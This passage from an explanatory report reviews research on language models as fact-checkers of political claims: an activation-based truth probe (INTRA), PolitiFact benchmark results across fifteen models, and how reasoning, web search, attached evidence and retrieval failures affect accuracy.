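1. It weights the tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", the word "Paris" probably matters more than "is". INTRA gives each token a score by multiplying its activations h<sub>i</sub> by a set of learned numbers θ and adding up the results. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with weight<sub>i</sub> = exp(θ · h<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(θ · h<sub>k</sub>). Three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 2, for example, would get weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The weighted average of the tokens' activations then represents the whole claim at that layer.

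2. It classifies the claim at each layer. A simple classifier multiplies the averaged activations by a second set of learned numbers, W, and turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the claim is true: p = σ(W · h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

3. It combines the layers. A probability of 0.7 may be high for one layer and ordinary for another, so INTRA first puts the probabilities from all the layers on a common scale (quantile normalisation). The final score is a weighted sum of the rescaled probabilities plus a constant. A regression learns these weights from a separate part of the training data.

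INTRA uses layers 11 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave an average ROC-AUC of 77.7, compared with 65.3 for the earliest layers and 68.0 for the last. Layer 16 alone scored 74.4, so combining layers helped a little.

#### How it compares with asking

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on claims made from PopQA, the questions about popular and obscure subjects that Mallen and colleagues had created. They tested it on different PopQA claims and on eight other sets. For comparison, they asked the models outright, with a prompt that contained ten examples and requested a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". These are the ROC-AUC scores with Llama 3.1 8B, and with the much larger GPT-4.1:

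| Claims | INTRA on Llama | Asking Llama | Asking GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA: popular and obscure subjects | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Wild Hallucinations: subjects missing from Wikipedia | 73.5 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| AVeriTeC: real claims checked by people | 66.7 | 62.9 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact: fact-checked claims in 25 languages | 57.1 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| UHead: claims from model-written texts | 66.4 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
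| Common Claims: statements generated by GPT-3 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 80.3 |
| Cities | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Companies | 93.0 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| CounterFact: simple facts and altered versions | 79.1 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| Average | 77.7 | 74.7 | 84.0 |

INTRA averaged 73.3 across Llama and two other small models, and asking averaged 72.0. On these models, INTRA was the best of the methods that use no outside evidence, but its lead comes entirely from PopQA, the source of its training claims. Without PopQA, asking averaged 72.6 and INTRA averaged 71.7.

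INTRA's results are more encouraging on rare facts. It beat the other methods in all five popularity groups of PopQA, from the most obscure subjects to the best known. On Wild Hallucinations, whose subjects don't appear in Wikipedia, it only tied with asking the model when tested on Llama, but it led by about five points on the other two small models. INTRA may therefore pick up some knowledge of obscure subjects that the models don't use in their answers.

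Neither approach worked well with small models on real fact-checked claims, which are the closest to PolitiFact's. INTRA scored 66.7 on AVeriTeC with Llama but only about 56 with the other two models, and between 57 and 59 on X-Fact with all three.

The comparison probably understates how well asking a model can work. "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers don't rank claims that get the same verdict, while INTRA can rank them from most to least doubtful. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 might have worked better. Asking also led to refusals, which reached 58% for claims in languages other than English. INTRA always gives a result and is faster, taking about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.25 for asking.

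INTRA's scores could help a model abstain, for example by withholding a verdict on claims that score in the middle of the range. But ROC-AUC measures only how well the scores rank claims, not how well they are calibrated, so a user would still need a sample of checked claims to decide where that middle range should start and end.

Outsiders can't apply INTRA to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because it needs the models' internal activations and OpenAI hasn't made them available. Vazhentsev and colleagues could likewise only ask GPT-4.1 for a verdict. This worked much better than INTRA did on small models, but they tested INTRA only on models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether a stronger model's activations would provide much information that its answers don't.

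## Do newer models, longer reasoning or added evidence remove the limits?

Newer models recall far more facts than GPT-4 did, and reasoning before answering improves their recall. But in a large 2025 test on PolitiFact claims, neither improvement made models reliable at checking claims from memory. Giving them evidence helped much more, partly because the evidence included PolitiFact's own verdicts. When the evidence doesn't include a published verdict, the gains range from almost nothing to 20 percentage points, and poor search results can lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have abstained.

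### Fifteen models on 6,137 claims

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on PolitiFact claims from 2007 to October 2024. The models saw each claim and its speaker, and chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or "Not Enough Information". Some were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some could search the web. In a further condition, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. These are the macro F1 scores for ten of the models on the same 6,137 claims:

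| Model | Memory only | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
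| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

The models score very low when working from memory alone. The smallest Llama model scored slightly below the 0.16 or so expected from picking labels at random. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label for 27% of the claims, while always answering "False" would have matched 31%. Of the models in the table, only o1 clearly beat that 31%, with 42%.

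It is hard to tell from two studies whether models have improved since 2023, because the studies apparently scored abstentions differently. Averaged over the six labels, GPT-4o got 25% of the claims right and o1 got 37% in DeVerna and colleagues' test. GPT-4 had also scored 37% in Quelle and Bovet's test. DeVerna and colleagues apparently counted abstentions as misses, while Quelle and Bovet apparently left them out. GPT-4o's precision from memory was much higher than its recall (0.41 against 0.25), as would happen if it often abstained. The two studies therefore can't show whether GPT-4o knew less than GPT-4 or just answered less often.

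### What the models of 2026 remember

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card published in August, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but with none of the models on DeVerna and colleagues' list. The card doesn't report a test of factual recall, so the best guide to what recent models know is a pair of question-answering tests that other sources report.

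SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short questions, each with a single correct answer, usually a date, a person, a number or a place. About 18% of them concern politics, according to the research group Epoch AI's page on the test. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%.

The other is FACTS Parametric, one of four tests in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite. The suite also includes FACTS Search, which lets models use the web. The scores for three models from 2025 come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that listed that model as the leader on both tests in March.

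| Model | FACTS Parametric (memory) | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from separate tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of search. The low memory score for Claude 4.5 Opus may also reflect abstention more than lack of knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI found that two smaller Claude models of the same generation declined to answer 64% and 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction telling models that this is "a guessing game, not a test", with no penalty for a wrong answer. Declined answers then fell from 15% to under 1% on average across the models it re-tested. Guessing makes the scores easier to compare, but a fact-checker shouldn't guess when it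 doesn't know the answer.

#### Answering a question and judging a claim

A score of 79% on such questions is more impressive than 79% on true-or-false claims, because guessing gets about half of true-or-false claims right but rarely produces a correct date. Recognising a right answer is also often easier than producing one, and the original questions were ones that GPT-4 found difficult.

Checking political claims also takes more than recall. A model could know the amount, the date and the prisoners' release behind Trump's claim about a ransom payment to Iran, and still have to decide whether the word "ransom" makes the statement Half True or Mostly False. Short-answer tests don't measure this judgment, so the rise from 54.5% to 72.1% shows that models have more facts to work with, but is little evidence of how well they would match PolitiFact's labels.

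*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts for which reliable sources give more than one answer, which is closer to checking a disputed claim. The three strongest models failed to recall any of the documented answers for only 2% to 3% of the questions. Recalling all of them was much harder. The best model with downloadable weights, which has over a trillion parameters, did so for 52% of the questions. A fact-checking model that recalls only one answer may wrongly reject a claim based on another.

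#### Size and cutoff dates

Larger models still do better on rare facts. In the same test, increasing Qwen3.5 from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters cut complete failures from 81% to 8.5%.

Small models have improved a great deal on exams, and by 2026 a model with 7 billion parameters could match the scores of a 2023 model ten times its size. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports no measurable improvement over time in how accurately models of a given size answered its factual questions. A newsroom that wants a small, cheap model therefore can't assume that a recent one will answer factual questions from memory as well as a large older one with the same exam scores.

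Newer models still have training cutoffs, though later ones. Google lists a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.7 Flash but warns that its knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025.

### Does reasoning help?

DeVerna and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a standard model from the same developer. From memory, o1 beat GPT-4o by 0.12, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.06, and o3-mini beat GPT-4o by only 0.01. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than plain Flash. The average gain over all four pairs is 0.04. They report 0.06, which covers only the three models that improved.

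This is a rough measure of the effect of reasoning because the paired models also differ in other ways. For instance, o3-mini is a small model, but it was compared with the full GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o mini.

Studies of factual recall are more encouraging. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11% to 12% of facts when they reasoned before answering, less than half the share they missed without reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning improved recall for every model and question set it covered, with the largest relative gains for weaker models.

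Much of that second result concerns pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified nearly doubled in some cases. This is good evidence that the model had stored facts it couldn't recall without reasoning. The improvement is less useful to someone checking a claim, who would see several different answers and not know which to believe. Gains on a single attempt were often smaller.

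Models may also reason less well about facts than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models, which already reason without being told to. On two sets of trivia questions, this raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points. It didn't help on mathematics, where three models got worse. Developers train reasoning largely on problems such as mathematics and coding, so the models may have learned to work through calculations better than they search their memory. The paper also found that training on factual questions can improve how they search it.

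Reasoning may have added so little on PolitiFact claims partly because DeVerna and colleagues tested early models, and later models may gain more. The six-way scoring probably matters too. Reasoning can help a model recall a vote or statistic, but it doesn't reveal where PolitiFact's editors draw the line between Half True and Mostly False. Scoring the same answers on a two-way scale would help separate these explanations.

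Reasoning can also make a model leave out correct information. *Blind Men and the Elephant* describes two cases in which, without reasoning, a model gave every documented answer, but after reasoning it treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

### Search that finds the fact-check

Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.23 to 0.57. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search "only moderate" in their abstract. That understates the improvement for OpenAI's models, while both of Google's Gemini models did slightly worse with search than without.

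Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to a source in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking never did. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble finding useful pages. The missing links don't prove this, because the models were instructed to return only a label and a justification and may have read pages without linking to them. Having a search tool brought no benefit.

GPT-4o Search included at least one link in 64% of its answers. In 46% of all its answers, it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. For those claims, the model could read the verdict instead of weighing evidence.

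The answers that linked to these articles can't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o Search matched PolitiFact's label for 77% of the claims. Even if it was right every time it linked to the original article, it would still have been right on about 57% of the other claims, twice GPT-4o's accuracy from memory. Some of those other answers may have come from a published verdict, because the model could have used the article without linking to it or relied on another fact-checker such as Snopes or FactCheck.org, which were also among its most cited sources.

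The sites that the GPT models cited were mostly reliable. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a plain-language summary of the study, puts the share of generally credible sources at nearly 99%. But the sites leaned left, judging by who shared them on Twitter, even when DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact. They couldn't tell whether the lean came from the model, the search engine or the news sites available, but the lean could make the verdicts less persuasive to conservative readers.

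### Summaries that contain the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues got their best results by giving the models evidence directly. They had GPT-3.5 summarise almost 24,500 PolitiFact articles and attached the verdict to each summary. A program then converted the summaries and each claim into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and added the closest three, six or nine summaries to the claim's prompt. For 98% of the claims, the closest six included the summary of the right article.

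The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average across models and settings. That percentage is large partly because the memory-only scores were low. GPT-4o Search, which started at 0.76, improved by only 21%, to 0.92.

The verdicts attached to the summaries also made the task much easier. A program that found the right summary and copied its verdict would get up to 98% of the labels right without understanding the evidence. Small models still did poorly (Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.38), but a high score from a large model doesn't prove that it could have reached the verdict itself. Removing the attached verdicts wouldn't be enough to fix the test. GPT-3.5 was given the verdict when it wrote each summary and was instructed to focus on the article's main conclusion, so the summary could still reveal the verdict.

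The system could still help editors find earlier fact-checks of repeated claims. But the database already contained the answer to every test claim. A fairer test of new claims would delete each claim's matching article from the database and leave the rest.

#### When to answer "Not Enough Information"

DeVerna and colleagues also used the summaries to test abstention. When the prompt lacked the right summary, they counted "Not Enough Information" as correct. When the prompt included it, they counted any of the six truth labels as correct in this test, even if it was the wrong label for the claim.

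The models were poor at deciding when to abstain. They abstained on about 10% of the claims, but the right summary was missing for only about 3%, so at most three in ten abstentions could have been justified by this standard. They also often gave a verdict when the summary was missing. Their overall accuracy still looked high because giving a verdict was nearly always the correct choice.

The standard is somewhat harsh, because a model might know enough to judge a claim without the summary, or find what it needs in a related one. The models did respond to missing evidence to some extent. They abstained almost twice as often on Pants on Fire claims, for which the search missed the right summary more often.

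GPT-4o was 86% accurate with the summaries, and much of the remaining 14% was also due to abstention. When it gave a label, it was right about 97% of the time on average across the six labels.

### Is access to information the real bottleneck?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, rather than by how they reason about it. Their results support the claim that lacking the right information limits models, but are weak evidence that reasoning matters less, because a model that can copy a verdict hardly has to reason.

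Quelle and Bovet came closer to testing it in 2023. They let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search Google but removed PolitiFact from the results. A model could search up to three times before it had to answer. The table gives averages calculated from their results, in percent:

| Scoring | GPT-3.5, memory | GPT-3.5, Google | GPT-4, memory | GPT-4, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, claims on the false side | 84.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 78.6 |
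| Two-way, claims on the true side | 42.5 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 77.7 |
| Two-way, all claims | 63.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Six-way, all claims | 24.7 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 34.4 |

Under two-way scoring, search raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by almost 10 points and GPT-4's by 3. All of the improvement came from true claims, which both models had rejected too often. GPT-4 became less accurate on false claims.

Under six-way scoring, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2 points with search, whereas GPT-4o's score in the 2025 study almost tripled once it could search a web that included PolitiFact. This contrast is the strongest sign that much of the later gain depended on published verdicts, but it isn't proof, because GPT-4o was a newer model with a different search tool. Blocking PolitiFact and other fact-checkers in GPT-4o's search would show whether it did.

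Quelle and Bovet's figures may understate the benefit of search if searching led the models to judge claims on which they would otherwise have abstained. The filter also missed a CNN page headed "Fact-checking Trump tweets on Obama's payments to Iran" in the results for the claim about Iran.

#### Two searches that went differently

In April 2016, Donald Trump said that Ted Cruz was "mathematically out of winning the race" for the Republican nomination. One of Quelle and Bovet's models searched three times for delegate counts and rated the claim "mostly-true", as PolitiFact had. Six-way scoring counts this as fully correct, even though the model's reasoning was poor. Its explanation was that Cruz was technically still in the race because Trump hadn't yet secured the 1,237 delegates he needed. PolitiFact had worked out that Cruz needed at least 678 more delegates with only 674 left to win,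 and that his remaining hope was uncommitted delegates.

The information needed to check Paul Ryan's claim that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer American was on the web, but the model didn't find it because of its query. It searched for Miller's "current ownership and headquarters", which returned pages about the company as it was years after the claim. It never searched for Anheuser-Busch.

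#### Evidence without a verdict

A cleaner test gives models the right evidence and leaves the conclusion to them. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, did this with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to say whether a claim was supported or refuted, first from memory and then with the evidence sentences that come with each set of claims, mostly from Wikipedia. The ranges cover the five models:

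| Set of claims | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.14–0.20 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.01–0.08 |
| HOVER | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.01–0.10 |

Even with the right evidence, no model's accuracy exceeded 0.65 on HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and accuracy should be close to 1 if missing information were the only problem. Faulty labels and incomplete evidence could account for some of the errors, but these models often couldn't use the right information when they had it. The strongest models of 2026 would probably do better.

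Models also did worse when Bernardelle and colleagues placed the evidence within an unrelated passage. Accuracy was usually highest with the evidence at the beginning or end of the prompt, and tended to fall as the prompt grew longer. On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.82 with the evidence alone, but 0.52 with the evidence in the middle of a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, which was below the 0.62 it scored from memory. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, so this weakness depends on the model.

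DeVerna and colleagues are right that access to information is a major limit, but accuracy also depends on choosing the right query, finding the relevant passage and drawing the right conclusion from it.

### When search creates new errors

Real searches return irrelevant pages as well as useful ones. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, measured how this affects a model that would otherwise abstain. They had GPT-4o write news stories that contained errors, including some about events that never happened, such as Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers after his death. They split the stories into 697 claims and asked GPT-4o to check each one, first from memory and then with up to five results from a Google search that used the claim itself as the query.

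| GPT-4o's answer | True claims, memory | True claims, search | False claims, memory | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search cut the share of claims that GPT-4o left without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share it judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%. The share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 91% to 84%. Search produced 144 more correct verdicts and 59 more wrong ones, so it was worthwhile unless a wrong verdict did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

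GPT-4o did worse with search on true claims by every measure in the table, which that average does not show. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

When a search returned nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of 114 claims, and was right on 64 of those 74. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty results prompted it to guess "false". That guess was likely to be right in this test, because three quarters of the claims were false, but it would mostly produce errors on little-known true claims.

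#### Pages that models find but don't read

Search tools had improved by 2026. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training cutoffs, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Each claim stated either the current or the outdated fact, and the models judged whether it was accurate. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was right in 55.7% of its verdicts from memory and 97.5% with its usual web search. It also gave about 100 more verdicts with search. Six set-ups of open models scored 46% to 58% from memory and 77% to 94% with a fixed set of search results.

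Search therefore removed most of the limit that the cutoff imposes, at least for simple facts. The remaining errors often came from shallow reading. In more than half of its searches, Luna answered from the previews on the results page without opening any of the results. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

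To see whether reading the page would help, Walters and colleagues tested three open models on 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. The correct answer was always "inaccurate". The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim:

| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
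| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma improved with search and stopped making the error once it had the page. In all 14 of its failures with search, it hadn't opened any pages. Qwen did far better with no evidence than with search. The search previews probably misled it, since the results for 33 of 47 athletes mentioned the old club.

Qwen sometimes named an athlete's old club even when the prompt included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. To find out why, Walters and colleagues gave it a prompt that stated the old club as a fact, followed by the page, and estimated which club each layer of the network favoured. When Qwen answered wrongly, the page had often still affected its calculations, because the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers and the old one overtook it only just before the answer.

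A simple change to the prompt fixed some failures of this kind. In another task, the models had to find the one outdated line in a list of otherwise true facts. When Walters and colleagues repeated the question after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed checks.
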